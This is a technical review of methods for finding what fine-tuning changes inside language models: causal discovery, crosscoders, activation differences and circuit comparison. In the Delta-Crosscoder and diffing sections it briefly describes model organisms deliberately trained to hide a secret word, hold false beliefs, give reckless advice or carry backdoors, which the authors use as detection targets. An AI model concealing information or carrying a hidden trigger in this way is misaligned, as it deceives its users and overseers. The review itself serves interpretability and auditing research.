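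*Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen, 2020) develops this into a general framework (JCI) for combining datasets from different circumstances, in which variables like C are called *context variables*. A context variable can stand for an intervention whose targets are unknown. Fine-tuning fits this description well, because the developer knows that training altered the network but not which units it altered in ways that matter. If unit i follows one function before the intervention and another after it, the pooled model describes both with a single rule that selects between them according to the value of C.

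Two of JCI's optional assumptions are that nothing in the system affects the context and that the context and the system have no hidden common cause. The first is often easy to justify, although a doctor who prescribes a drug after examining the patient violates it. The second is often harder to justify. Running the same prompts through two checkpoints satisfies both, because the activations don't affect which checkpoint the analyst loads and both checkpoints receive the same inputs.

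Because JCI is a framework rather than an algorithm, it works with any discovery method that can use such background knowledge, including FCI, which allows for hidden common causes among the units. Pooling can also preserve an edge that PC would remove if it ran on one checkpoint alone. In the masking example, X₁ and X₃ are independent in the fine-tuned model but not in the base model, so they are dependent in the pooled data and PC keeps their edge. A cancellation would have to hold in the mixture of both checkpoints to make PC remove an edge.

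The choice of test is critical, however. In the halving example, X₃ responds half as strongly to X₂ after fine-tuning, but if the units have a mean of zero, the average of X₃ stays the same. The partial correlation between C and X₃ given X₁ and X₂ is then exactly zero, so Fisher's test finds no change however many prompts the analyst uses. A test that can detect nonlinear dependence would find it. A simpler fix is to add the product of C and each earlier unit to the regression:

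X₃ = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + γC + δ₁(C × X₁) + δ₂(C × X₂) + residual.

Here δ₂ is the change in the effect of X₂, which is −0.4 in this example, and γ is any change in the baseline. The estimates of δ₁ and δ₂ equal the differences between the coefficients of two separate regressions, so pooling and ordered regression are equivalent in the linear case with a known order. The arrow from C shows only which unit's mechanism changed, and the product terms show which of its inputs had a different effect.

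Because a unit's inputs determine its output, PC has no variation left with which to test the unit's edges once the analyst records all those inputs. This test can still detect whether the unit's function differs between the checkpoints, provided that both produce similar input values. Without noise, however, it would detect even minute differences, so C would have an arrow to almost every unit.

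### Are the changes sparse?

A list of changed mechanisms is informative only if it is short, and some methods assume that it is. The *sparse mechanism shift hypothesis* is that when data from two settings differ, usually only a few mechanisms have changed. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) uses this hypothesis to infer the direction of causation.

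Suppose X₁ causes X₂, and only the distribution of X₁ changes. A correct description of the system has a distribution for X₁ and a rule for X₂ given X₁, and only the distribution needs updating. If the description has the direction backwards, both the distribution of X₂ and the rule for X₁ given X₂ need updating, so one change looks like two. The *Mechanism Shift Score* applies this to larger graphs by counting, for each candidate graph, how many variables' rules change between each pair of settings, or *environments*. The true graph always has the lowest count, though other graphs may tie with it.

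Breaking the ties can take many environments. Perry and colleagues derive a lower bound on the probability that the true graph is uniquely identified. If ten graphs fit the independences and each mechanism has a 50% chance of differing between any two environments, the bound reaches 95% only with 38 environments. If each mechanism has a 95% chance of differing, it reaches 95% only with 218. Comparing one base model with one fine-tuned model provides two environments, for which the bound guarantees nothing.

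In simulations with six variables and error-free tests, the score recovered the whole graph once there were enough environments. Running PC on data pooled from all environments recovered no more directions than PC would find in a single environment, because every mechanism changes at some point over many environments. With real tests, Fisher's test did noticeably worse than a kernel test that can detect nonlinear dependence.

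The order of computation in a transformer already gives the causal directions, so the score is of little use here. The hypothesis behind it still matters, because a short list of changed units would make fine-tuning much easier to understand. Perry and colleagues caution that it is a hypothesis about causal systems, not an established fact, and that it is hard to verify. In neural networks, anyone with both checkpoints can check it by comparing the weights. Taken literally, the hypothesis is false for fine-tuning, since even the reinforcement learning updates that left up to 96% of weights unchanged were spread over nearly every matrix.

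A weaker version might still be true, in which all mechanisms change but only a few changes are large enough to detect. Perry and colleagues point out that their method can work in that case. In most sciences, which changes are detectable depends on the limited sample size. With a million prompts, almost every change is detectable, so the analyst would again have to set a sensible threshold on size, then check whether only a few changes exceed it. The answer may well differ between a narrow fine-tune on one task and a broad one that turns a base model into an assistant.

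Checkpoints saved during fine-tuning could supply more environments, but they would not satisfy the other assumptions behind the score. Perry and colleagues require each environment to arise independently from a shared starting model, whereas each checkpoint develops from the previous one. They also assume that a change in one mechanism carries no information about changes in others. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together to reduce a single loss, so a change in one unit often makes a matching change elsewhere more likely. They allow hidden common causes only if these are constant within each environment, but a prompt's topic affects many units at once and differs between prompts given to the same checkpoint.

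### Running the same prompts through both models

An analyst with two checkpoints can record both on the same prompts, whereas geneticists comparing healthy and diseased tissue usually have different patients in each group. None of the methods above takes full advantage of the shared prompts.

Günther and colleagues use rivers in different catchments to show how shared conditions can help. Large-scale weather is a common cause of several variables in every catchment, and it may not have been measured. But if it is the same for all catchments on a given day, comparing catchments on the same day removes its influence. Their algorithm does this by adding a variable that labels the time step. Economists use the same idea in fixed-effects models.

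With two checkpoints, the prompt plays the role of the day. Suppose a unit Y depends on an earlier unit X with strength b in the base model and b′ in the fine-tuned model, and also receives a contribution H from units that the analyst did not record. If H is the same in both checkpoints on each prompt, subtracting one recording of Y from the other gives

Y′ − Y = b(X′ − X) + (b′ − b)X′,

where the dashes mark the fine-tuned model. H has disappeared. The analyst can regress the difference in Y on two quantities, the difference in X and the fine-tuned model's X, and the coefficient of the latter is the change in the direct effect. This works even if H is a common cause of X and Y, which would bias an ordinary regression.

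H will rarely be exactly the same, because fine-tuning changes the unrecorded units too. Any change in H that correlates with X will still bias the result, as in the earlier example where the weight from H to Y doubled. Günther and colleagues likewise say that their method cannot remove confounding by hidden variables within the system. It removes only the influence of contexts that stay constant across datasets or over time.

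Pairing makes the estimates more precise even when the unrecorded contributions change, as long as those contributions remain similar. If they are independent of X and correlate at 0.9 between the checkpoints, pairing reduces the standard error of a change in the halving example from 0.014 to 0.0045 with 10,000 prompts. An analyst who used different prompts for each checkpoint would need ten times as many to get the same precision.

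Standard tests have to be adapted to benefit from paired recordings. DCI's F-tests assume that the two samples are independent, so on paired recordings they overstate the uncertainty and miss small changes. Adding a label for every prompt to the pooled data causes a different problem, because the prompt and the checkpoint together determine every activation, and a test that conditions on both has no variation to use. Günther and colleagues warn of similar deterministic relations between their labels and the contexts they stand for. A bootstrap avoids both problems. The analyst repeatedly draws whole texts at random, with replacement, keeps each text's two recordings together, and re-estimates the change in every coefficient. The spread of those estimates measures the uncertainty and accounts for the correlation between tokens from the same text.

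## Causal discovery tried on language-model internals

Apparently nobody has published an attempt to run PC or ordered regression on a base model and its fine-tuned version, though anyone with the two checkpoints and a set of prompts could try it. Searches of recent preprints found no such study using PC or FCI. The searches did not include separate queries for DCI or other difference-graph methods, and they covered only preprints, so one may exist. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the connection between causal discovery and AI interpretability an "emerging frontier", and nearly all the related experiments date from 2026. Those that fit a causal graph to internal activations do so for one model at a time, and those that compare activations between models use plain correlations.

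### Graphs over words and concepts

Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023) reported the oldest of these experiments, and the one closest to PC in method, in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*. They derived partial correlations from a transformer's attention and passed them to an algorithm related to FCI. However, the variables in their graphs are the tokens of one input, not units of the network.

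In the deepest attention layer, each token's output is an average of vectors from all the tokens, weighted by the attention matrix A. If those vectors are uncorrelated between tokens and have equal variance, the covariance matrix of the outputs is AAᵀ. The algorithm computes all its partial correlations from this covariance matrix, so each text needs only one pass through the model and gets its own graph.

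Rohekar and colleagues assume faithfulness, which an ordinary attention pattern can violate. Suppose the first of three tokens attends only to itself, the second splits its attention equally between itself and the first, and the third splits its attention equally between itself and the second. The correlation is then 0.71 between the first and second tokens, 0.50 between the second and third, and zero between the first and third. The algorithm therefore makes the second token a collider, which rules out any effect of the second on the third, even though the third attends to the second. If attention weights are total effects, as Rohekar and colleagues interpret them, the zero weight from the third token to the first requires a direct effect that exactly cancels the path through the second. Real attention weights are never exactly zero, but many are close to it.

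To validate the graphs, they looked for the smallest set of tokens whose removal changes a prediction. They used BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. For reviews of 60 tokens, their method needed to remove 3.5 tokens on average, compared with 13.1 for a search guided by attention weights alone and 6.4 for an improved version of that search. The graphs evidently help pick out influential words, but this experiment doesn't test whether individual edges are correct.

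An analyst could draw such a graph for the same sentence in both checkpoints, and the nodes would match. A difference between the graphs would show that the checkpoints relate the words differently, but not which head or neuron was responsible, because a change anywhere earlier in the network could alter attention in the last layer.

Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, work even further from the network's internals. They prompt a model to name concepts that distinguish the classes in a task, such as sensitivity to light in diagnosing migraine, and to label texts with them. The model also rewrites the texts to vary one concept at a time. A discovery algorithm called σ-CG, which allows cycles, then builds a graph from the labels. They applied the method to three language models. Comparing two checkpoints this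 way would describe how their answers depend on concepts, though the two checkpoints might produce different concepts. The graph also contains no internal units, so it could not show where in the network a change occurred.

### A graph of features from one layer

In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 256 features on layer 12 of the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium and averaged the activations over each prompt. They kept the 64 features that were active most often and learned a separate graph for each of three reasoning datasets, with 300 examples per dataset.

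Their method searches for the best-scoring graph instead of testing for independence. If C is the table of feature activations, it looks for a matrix of weights W that minimises

‖C − CW‖² + λ₁‖W‖₁ + λ₂h(W).

The first term measures the error in predicting each feature's activation from the others. The second favours sparse graphs, and the third penalises cycles. Meherab and colleagues call the method DAGMA-style, although their formula for h(W) comes from an older method, NOTEARS. The resulting graphs have between 226 and 260 edges, about 11 to 13% of the possible pairs.

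None of those edges can be a causal effect inside GPT-2. The autoencoder computes all 64 features from the same layer's activations, so no feature is an input to another. They correlate because they share inputs, and perhaps also because the autoencoder keeps only the 13 strongest features for each prompt, so keeping one can exclude another. The arrows also can't reflect an order of computation, because there is none among the features. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that methods of this family can succeed on synthetic benchmarks just by using differences in the variables' variances. Something similar could be setting the arrows' directions here.

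The paper checks its graph by intervening on the fitted equations, not on the language model. Setting feature i to zero changes the equations' prediction for feature j by exactly the fitted weight times feature i's activation. The *Causal Fidelity Score* divides the average change for a feature with many outgoing edges by the average change for a random feature, and caps each ratio at 10. Features chosen from the graph scored 5.7, compared with 3.4 for those chosen by how much their activation varies, 2.5 for those chosen by activation size, and 1.0 for random ones.

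A high score is almost guaranteed if the random features often have no outgoing edges, because the denominator is then nearly zero. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that many ratios hit the cap for this reason, and conclude that the reported score is a lower bound. But if 45% of the ratios were at the cap and the rest averaged 2, the score would be 5.6. The score is therefore mostly evidence that some features in the fitted graph have outgoing edges and others don't.

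A real intervention would overwrite a feature's activation in GPT-2 and measure features in later layers. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) explains that this step is necessary because statistics computed from activations alone, including correlations, do not determine how much editing a feature would change the output.

Applied to two checkpoints, this method would show which features tend to be active on the same prompts and whether that changed. It could not attribute the change to a connection between the features. It would also need the same feature dictionary for both checkpoints, whereas Meherab and colleagues train a new one for each dataset.

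### Regression in the order of computation

CircuitLasso, a method by Yin and colleagues, is essentially the ordered regression described earlier with an added penalty that sets weak coefficients to zero. They acknowledge that activations have no independent noise and that unrecorded units act as hidden common causes. They therefore treat the coefficients as a ranking of dependencies rather than exact causal effects.

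Yin and colleagues' evaluation of CircuitLasso is the most informative of these experiments because the right answer is known. They used InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with circuits that researchers built in. They compared CircuitLasso with *edge attribution patching* and an improved version of that method on 16 synthetic tasks and on indirect-object identification, the earlier task with Mary and John. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how replacing each component's activation would affect the output. Missing edges and false edges both count as errors.

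| Method | Average errors per task | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16 seconds |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.61 | 34 seconds |
| Improved edge attribution patching | 2.98 | 49 seconds |

The regression is therefore about as accurate as methods that use the model's gradients, and faster, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to work from recorded activations. But the circuits are tiny. The 16 synthetic ones have 53 edges in total, or 3.3 each. On average, CircuitLasso misses 1.9 edges per circuit, which is more than half, and the improved patching method misses 1.65, or half. CircuitLasso adds only 0.44 false edges per circuit, so the edges it reports are more reliable than its omissions.

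Yin and colleagues also made the regression easier by combining ordinary prompts with altered versions that change the information relevant to the task. These changes make the relevant units vary, which random web text might not do.

The method can draw false edges between sparse features that share inputs. Yin and colleagues analysed GPT-2 Small using 32,768 features per layer and 8,551 sentences. They averaged each feature over the sentence and regressed each layer on the one before. They found an edge from a feature for hunger and thirst in layer 11 to a feature for words ending in "-self" in layer 12. They consider this edge spurious and suggest that the two concepts often occur in the same sentence. Averaging over a sentence makes such errors more likely, because two features can appear related even if they respond to different words.

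Nobody has fitted CircuitLasso to two checkpoints and compared the results. If someone did, its penalty could create false changes. When two earlier units carry nearly the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, and a slight difference in the data can reverse the choice. Subtracting the two graphs would then show one edge lost and another gained. Fitting both checkpoints together and penalising the differences between their coefficients would probably work better, because an edge would then count as changed only if the data required it.

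### Correlated attention heads

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, use an approach from brain imaging to measure functional connectivity between attention heads. They reduce each head's output at each token to one number, the length of the output vector, and correlate these numbers between heads over a large sample of text.

They also compute a partial correlation, but unlike the one in PC, it controls only for the length of the residual-stream vector and not for the other heads. In GPT-2 Small that vector has 768 coordinates, so controlling for its length alone doesn't account for most of what the heads share.

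To see whether the correlations reflect real structure, Li, Han and colleagues grouped the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small into communities that tend to be active together. They compared these communities with the indirect-object circuit, whose 26 heads, including the name movers and backup heads, fall into seven classes. They measured agreement by normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the communities carry no information about the classes and 1 if the two groupings match exactly. Agreement was 0.41 with ordinary correlations and 0.37 with partial ones. A copy of the network with random weights scored 0.05.

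Chance agreement is higher than the random network suggests, though. Shuffling the class labels among the 26 heads while keeping the trained model's communities gave an average score of about 0.17. The real scores are still clearly higher, with p-values of 0.0003 and 0.002. Depth could explain part of the remaining gap. The name movers are late in the network and the heads that detect repeated words are earlier, so communities that only grouped heads by layer would partly match the classes. Shuffling labels only between heads at similar depths would test this.

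Attention heads in the same layer correlate strongly in every model examined, because they all read the same residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, groups of four heads also share the matrices that produce their keys and values. The average absolute correlation was 0.36 between heads in the same group and 0.18 between heads in different groups of the same layer. A transformer computes the heads of a layer in parallel, so none of these correlations comes from one head affecting another.

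Li, Han and colleagues also used the weights to calculate, for each pair of heads in different layers, how strongly the later head can read what the earlier head writes. If correlated activity came mainly from direct connections, pairs with stronger connections should correlate more. Across all pairs, the relationship between the two measures was close to zero (−0.03 in GPT-2 Small, 0.00 in Pythia-160M and 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B). It was stronger in some parts of the networks, reaching 0.40 in the early layers of Pythia. The weights show only what a connection could carry, so a perfect match would be surprising. Still, if fine-tuning changed the correlation between two heads, these figures give little reason to look for the cause in the connection between them.

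The paper also compares GPT-2 Small with Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers and heads, on the same text. The two models' correlations differ considerably, so the measure reflects training as well as architecture. But the models' developers trained them separately rather than fine-tuning one from the other, so a head in one model has no particular relation to the head at the same position in the other. Different random starting weights could account for much of the difference in correlations.

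Li, Han and colleagues leave the comparison of training checkpoints to future work. They describe functional connectivity as "correlational, not causal" and say it cannot distinguish direct interactions from shared upstream influences or indirect effects. They propose using it to generate hypotheses that interventions can test, which is a reasonable use with fine-tuned models too.

### Correlation graphs before and after further training

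Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, build a graph for each text from the correlations between the coordinates of one layer's output. A simple predictor trained on these graphs explained 85 to 91% of the variance in how well the model predicts the text, compared with about 40% for predictors trained on the activations themselves.

They also intervened in the actual models by setting the most highly connected 1% of coordinates to zero in a middle layer of five Qwen2.5 models. This reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 45 to 70%, while removing a random 1% reduced it by less than 1%. The experiment shows that the hubs matter to the output, but not whether the edges carry influence, since coordinates of the same layer do not affect one another.

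One of their experiments compares checkpoints. They continued from a late checkpoint of Pythia-160M and examined it after 1,000 to 16,000 further training steps. The relative difference in the weights grew from 1.6% to 8.7% over that range. They then trained a pair of neural networks to recognise which graphs from two checkpoints came from the same text. The matching score stayed above 0.96 throughout, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

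Zheng and colleagues conclude that the graphs are a robust fingerprint of a model, but the result is less useful for locating changes. GPT-2 and Pythia, which have no training in common, still reach 0.92, so there is little room for differences between checkpoints to show in the score. The matching networks can also learn to compensate for any edge that changes in the same way on every text, which is the kind of change an analyst would want to find.

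In *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) compare real base models with their fine-tuned versions to detect whether one model derives from another. They use independent component analysis to find, in each model, 64 groups of neurons that tend to be active together. They then correlate the activity of every group in one model with that of every group in the other on the same texts, and report the highest of the 4,096 correlations. It was 0.95 between Llama-2-7B and its chat version, and 0.96 between Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version.

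They also compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with other models of the same architecture:

| Model | Further training from Llama 2 | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna v1.5 | 370 million tokens | 0.60 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | 13 billion tokens | 0.96 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion tokens | 0.92 |
| Llemma | 700 billion tokens | 0.83 |
| Amber | none, trained separately | 0.30 |
| OpenLLaMA | none, trained separately | 0.21 |

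The score is meant to separate models related to Llama 2 from unrelated ones, and it does. It does not track the amount of further training, since Vicuna had the least of the related models but scores lowest among them. The score also cannot show where two models differ, because it is the highest of 4,096 correlations, and one closely matching group of neurons is enough to make it high. The other correlations might help locate changes, since a group in the base model with no close match in the fine-tuned one would be a natural place to look. Liu and colleagues do not use them that way.

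An experimenter could test this directly with InterpBench, whose networks have known circuits. They could train a second version of one network in which a chosen connection is weaker or absent, run PC on both versions and subtract the graphs, then fit an ordered regression to the same activations. This would show how often each method finds the altered edge and how many false changes it adds. The experimenter would have to confirm that training changed only the intended connection, and would also want larger circuits, since most of the existing ones have two to four edges.

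## What activation differences and interventions locate

Interpretability researchers call the comparison of a base model with its fine-tuned version *model diffing*, and most of their methods don't estimate a causal graph. Some compare the two models' activations or outputs on the same text. Others overwrite activations and measure what changes downstream. With the best of these methods, researchers can work out what a model learned without access to its training data, but finding the connections that training changed is harder.

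### Features that look new

A crosscoder describes both models with one dictionary of features. As Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, explain, it computes one activation fⱼ(x) for each feature j on a text x. It then uses that number to reconstruct both models' residual streams at one layer (apart from a constant):

base stream ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ(base)

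tuned stream ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ(tuned)

Each feature has one activation but two directions. If only the fine-tuned model uses a feature, training the crosscoder should shrink its base direction to zero. Analysts compare the lengths of the two directions with

Δ = ½ [1 + (‖d(tuned)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / max(‖d(tuned)‖, ‖d(base)‖)],

which is 1 if the base direction has vanished and ½ if the lengths are equal. Minder and colleagues label a feature *chat-only* if Δ is at least 0.9, since their fine-tuned model is a chat model.

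Many features that appear chat-only in the original crosscoder also exist in the base model. They appear chat-only because of the sparsity penalty in the crosscoder's training loss, which adds λfⱼ(‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(tuned)‖) for each feature to the squared reconstruction error.

*Complete shrinkage* happens when a concept is weaker in the base model. Suppose its strength is 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.3 in the base model, and λ is 0.6. The loss is then smallest when each reconstruction falls 0.3 short, at 0.7 for the fine-tuned model and 0 for the base model. This makes Δ 1, although the true strengths would give 0.85.

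In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder uses different features to describe the same concept in the two models. In the simplest case, the concept has the same direction d in both. One shared feature incurs a penalty of 2λf‖d‖, and two separate features, one for each model, incur λf‖d‖ each. The totals are equal, so the loss does not favour the shared feature, which is the correct description. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in a trained crosscoder, with one chat-only feature and one base-only feature that had identical directions.

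Their check, *Latent Scaling*, scales a feature's contribution to the fine-tuned model to best fit the base model's activations. It then does the same for the fine-tuned model's activations and divides the first scaling factor by the second. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.3, the concept's true relative strength. Applying the check separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and its reconstruction error shows which artefact is responsible.

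Minder and colleagues applied this to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, at layer 13. The original crosscoder labelled 3,176 features chat-only, and most failed the check. They then trained a crosscoder with a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch and puts no penalty on length. Under this rule, duplicating a feature uses a second slot, so the loss discourages it. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed.

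They also tested whether the features matter by adding the features' chat contributions to the base model's activations, running the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measuring how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. Adding all the features closed 78% of the gap over the first nine tokens of a response. Of the 3,176 features with the highest Δ, the top half closed 50% and the bottom half 6%. In the original crosscoder, features with a higher Δ closed no more of the gap than those with a lower one.

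About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Substituting the chat model's activations on those markers alone worked about as well as adding the best half of the features. An analyst who compared the checkpoints only on web text, which has no such markers, could miss much of what chat training changed.

Even after the correction, a chat-only feature may not be new. Barez and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can rotate a feature's direction, and that current dictionary methods cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. They recommend treating chat-only features as hypotheses.

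A feature's location is also imprecise, because a difference in the residual stream at layer 13 could originate in any earlier layer. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) makes this objection to crosscoders and instead learns a sparse correction that, when added to the base model's MLP computation, reproduces the fine-tuned model's. Each feature of the correction describes a change in what an MLP block computes. This is much closer to identifying a changed mechanism, though only for MLP blocks.

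### Small changes from narrow training

Crosscoders do worse when fine-tuning covers one narrow subject. The features it affects are rarely active and contribute little to the reconstruction, so the dictionary's limited slots go to features that both models share. One remedy is to train the dictionary on the difference between the two models' activations. Subtracting removes whatever is identical in both models before training starts. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) uses this approach in one of the two designs it compares.

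*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) combines the two ideas. It reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models, and adds a loss term that requires those features to predict the activation difference. The training text includes responses written by each model, which makes the fine-tuned behaviour more likely to appear in it.

Researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten *model organisms*, models deliberately trained to have a known peculiarity. One believed false facts about baking cakes, another hid the word "gold" while giving hints about it, and several gave reckless advice. In all ten, Delta-Crosscoder found at least one feature that could strengthen or suppress the behaviour. Another crosscoder, with designated shared features, succeeded on six, and standard BatchTopK versions succeeded on four or five.

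The experimenters knew what they were looking for when they made those judgements. In a stricter comparison, an AI grader saw only the strongest examples of a feature and a pair of steered responses, and had to guess what the training was about. The grader's scores were comparable to the best published results for an older method based on average activation differences, except on a model that had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers, where the older method did better.

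As a control, Kassem and colleagues ran Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each feature has one direction per model, and one model's share of their combined length stayed between 0.492 and 0.506 for every feature, so the method found no false differences. But this test is easy to pass, because identical models have no activation differences. A harder test would compare two models fine-tuned on the same data in different orders.

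Adding a feature's direction to the *base* model's activations often produced the fine-tuned behaviour. Adding the cake feature's direction, for example, made the base model endorse a false claim about oven temperatures that it normally rejected. The base model's later layers could evidently already respond to that direction, which suggests that fine-tuning mainly changed how strongly earlier layers produce it. The experiment does not identify the units responsible.

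### A direction shared by every prompt

Averaging activation differences is simpler than training a dictionary, and it works surprisingly well after narrow fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both models on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated the average difference into words the model associates with it, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model generated text. Both the words and the generated text tended to reveal the subject of the fine-tuning, although the web texts were unrelated to it.

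The experimenters gave this information to an AI agent and asked it to identify the training objective of each of 33 model organisms. When it could ask the models five questions, the agent got at least the broad objective right for 91% of them. An agent without the activation differences did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

They also tested whether the direction affects predictions. If P projects an activation onto the average difference, they replaced each fine-tuned activation with

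P h(base) + (I − P) h(tuned).

The intervention restores the base model's value along that one direction and leaves everything else unchanged. It made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse in all three models, while the same intervention along control directions (differences between pairs of ordinary activations) usually had little effect. On ordinary text, it improved predictions in the Qwen and Llama models. In those two models, the direction therefore helps on the fine-tuning data and hurts on ordinary text, which is what overfitting would produce. The test on ordinary text was inconclusive in Gemma because replacing activations along the control directions was also disruptive.

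Minder, Slocum and colleagues caution against generalising from this success. Mixing one ordinary text into the fine-tuning data for every ten specialised ones made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts, the agent's average grade was no higher than the grade for identifying the broad subject. Ordinary chat training left minimal traces or none. Model organisms are therefore easier to diagnose than typical fine-tuned models. The same caveat applies to Delta-Crosscoder's ten successes, because its test models come from the same families.

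The result also shows that any comparison based on correlations can miss a change. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to the residual stream on every prompt, the averages change but all the correlations at that layer stay the same. PC and the slopes of an ordered regression would miss this change, though the baseline term in the pooled regression would detect it. Comparing averages, however, would miss the change in the halving example, where the average of X₃ stays at zero.

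*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the models' logits instead of their activations. It subtracts the base model's logits from the fine-tuned model's on ordinary text and lists the tokens that most often receive the largest increases. This list revealed the training subject better than average activation differences did at every ratio of specialised to ordinary data tested. For a model with many deliberately implanted biases, the list contained words related to about a third of them. The method does not locate changes inside the network, but it can suggest which behaviours to investigate there.

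### Edges that matter for a task

Circuit comparison can name individual edges. Wang, Hu and colleagues, whose arithmetic circuits appeared earlier, first paired each problem with a corrupted version, for example one with a different arithmetic operation. They then scored each edge by

|(e(corrupted) − e(clean)) · average gradient of the loss|,

where e is the activation that the edge carries. They averaged the gradient over five steps between the clean and corrupted activations. The score estimates how much the loss would change if this edge alone carried the corrupted signal.

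The comparison of circuits before and after fine-tuning used the edges with scores above the 95th percentile. Added nodes appeared in the middle and later layers, while the changed edges were mostly in the middle layers.

Some evidence suggests that these layers matter. Wang, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the model again with LoRA, giving extra capacity to the five layers where the most edges had changed. Accuracy on addition and subtraction reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when five random layers got the same extra capacity. The advantage was 10.5 percentage points on number sequences but only 0.5 on multiplication and division. Because the changed edges clustered in the middle layers, a better control would choose its random layers from the middle too.

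A percentile threshold makes individual edges harder to interpret. Wang, Hu and colleagues describe their threshold as dynamic. If they calculated it separately for each checkpoint, the number of edges above it is fixed, so each edge that rises above it forces another below. An edge could then count as deleted even if its own score had not changed.

Like a total effect, an edge's score also depends on the mechanisms downstream of it. In a chain A → B → C, a change to B → C alters the score of A → B. Edge scores therefore show where a task's information flow changed, which may not be where the mechanism changed.

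Scores also vary between samples of prompts. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) scored edges on ten samples and found that 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 had both positive and negative scores, as did 6.5% in a Qwen2.5 model on another task. It recommends resampling the prompts and removing unstable edges. Wang, Hu and colleagues take absolute values, which hides these changes of sign.

A more exact method is to remove edges one at a time and measure the effect of each removal. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the best-known algorithm for this, ACDC, which works backwards from the output and permanently removes an edge if doing so changes the predictions by less than a threshold. On a task about comparing years, ACDC reduced 32,000 possible edges in GPT-2 Small to 68. It has to run the model again for every edge it considers, whereas gradient scores need only a few passes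 per prompt pair.

Two different circuits can also support the same behaviour. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) repeatedly removed weak edges from a model's circuit and trained a small LoRA adapter to reproduce the original model's outputs through the remaining edges. In 30 of 32 combinations of model and task, the final circuit was smaller than the best one found without changing the weights, by a factor of eight on average. Light training can therefore reroute a behaviour while largely preserving it. Ordinary fine-tuning is not designed to shrink circuits, so the experiment does not show how often it reroutes behaviour.

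### When an intervention creates its own evidence

Circuit methods rely on interventions, and an intervention can put a network into a state that no prompt would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric argument for this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1. One prompt gives the values (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). An experimenter who takes the first neuron's value from the first prompt and the second neuron's value from the second prompt gets (1, 1), which lies outside the disc even though each value occurs naturally.

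Grant and colleagues prove that this eventually happens for nearly any shape except a box aligned with the axes, where every combination of values can occur. A transformer's activations don't come close to filling such a box. In an MLP with more neurons than inputs, changing one neuron's weighted sum while holding the rest fixed normally gives a combination that no input could produce. The same determinism that makes PC fail therefore also makes interventions less natural.

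Some of these departures are harmless, for example if the change in activation does not affect later layers. Others activate pathways that are normally inactive. Suppose a later unit fires only when the two neurons add up to more than 1.5. Natural activations add up to at most 1.41, so the unit never fires on them, but it does fire at (1, 1). The experimenter may then conclude that the neurons have an effect that never occurs in normal use.

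Grant and colleagues found that three common techniques, including reconstruction by sparse autoencoders, produce unnatural activations, but they caution that this alone does not invalidate the results. Identifying the harmful cases is harder. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides a test by giving a pretrained model extra pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts. Because the experimenters know where these pathways are, they can check whether a proposed detector catches interventions that succeed through them.

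Patching activations from one checkpoint into the other carries the same risk. In Gemma, for example, the fine-tuned model's activations had moved so far that restoring the base model's values along almost any direction disrupted the model. Interventions can also leave real effects undetected when other components compensate, as backup heads do.

Another problem is how researchers choose between circuits. They usually prefer the one with the highest faithfulness, which they test by replacing the activations outside the circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits with the same number of edges and checked whether the more faithful circuit in each pair also agreed with the full model's answers more often on new prompts.

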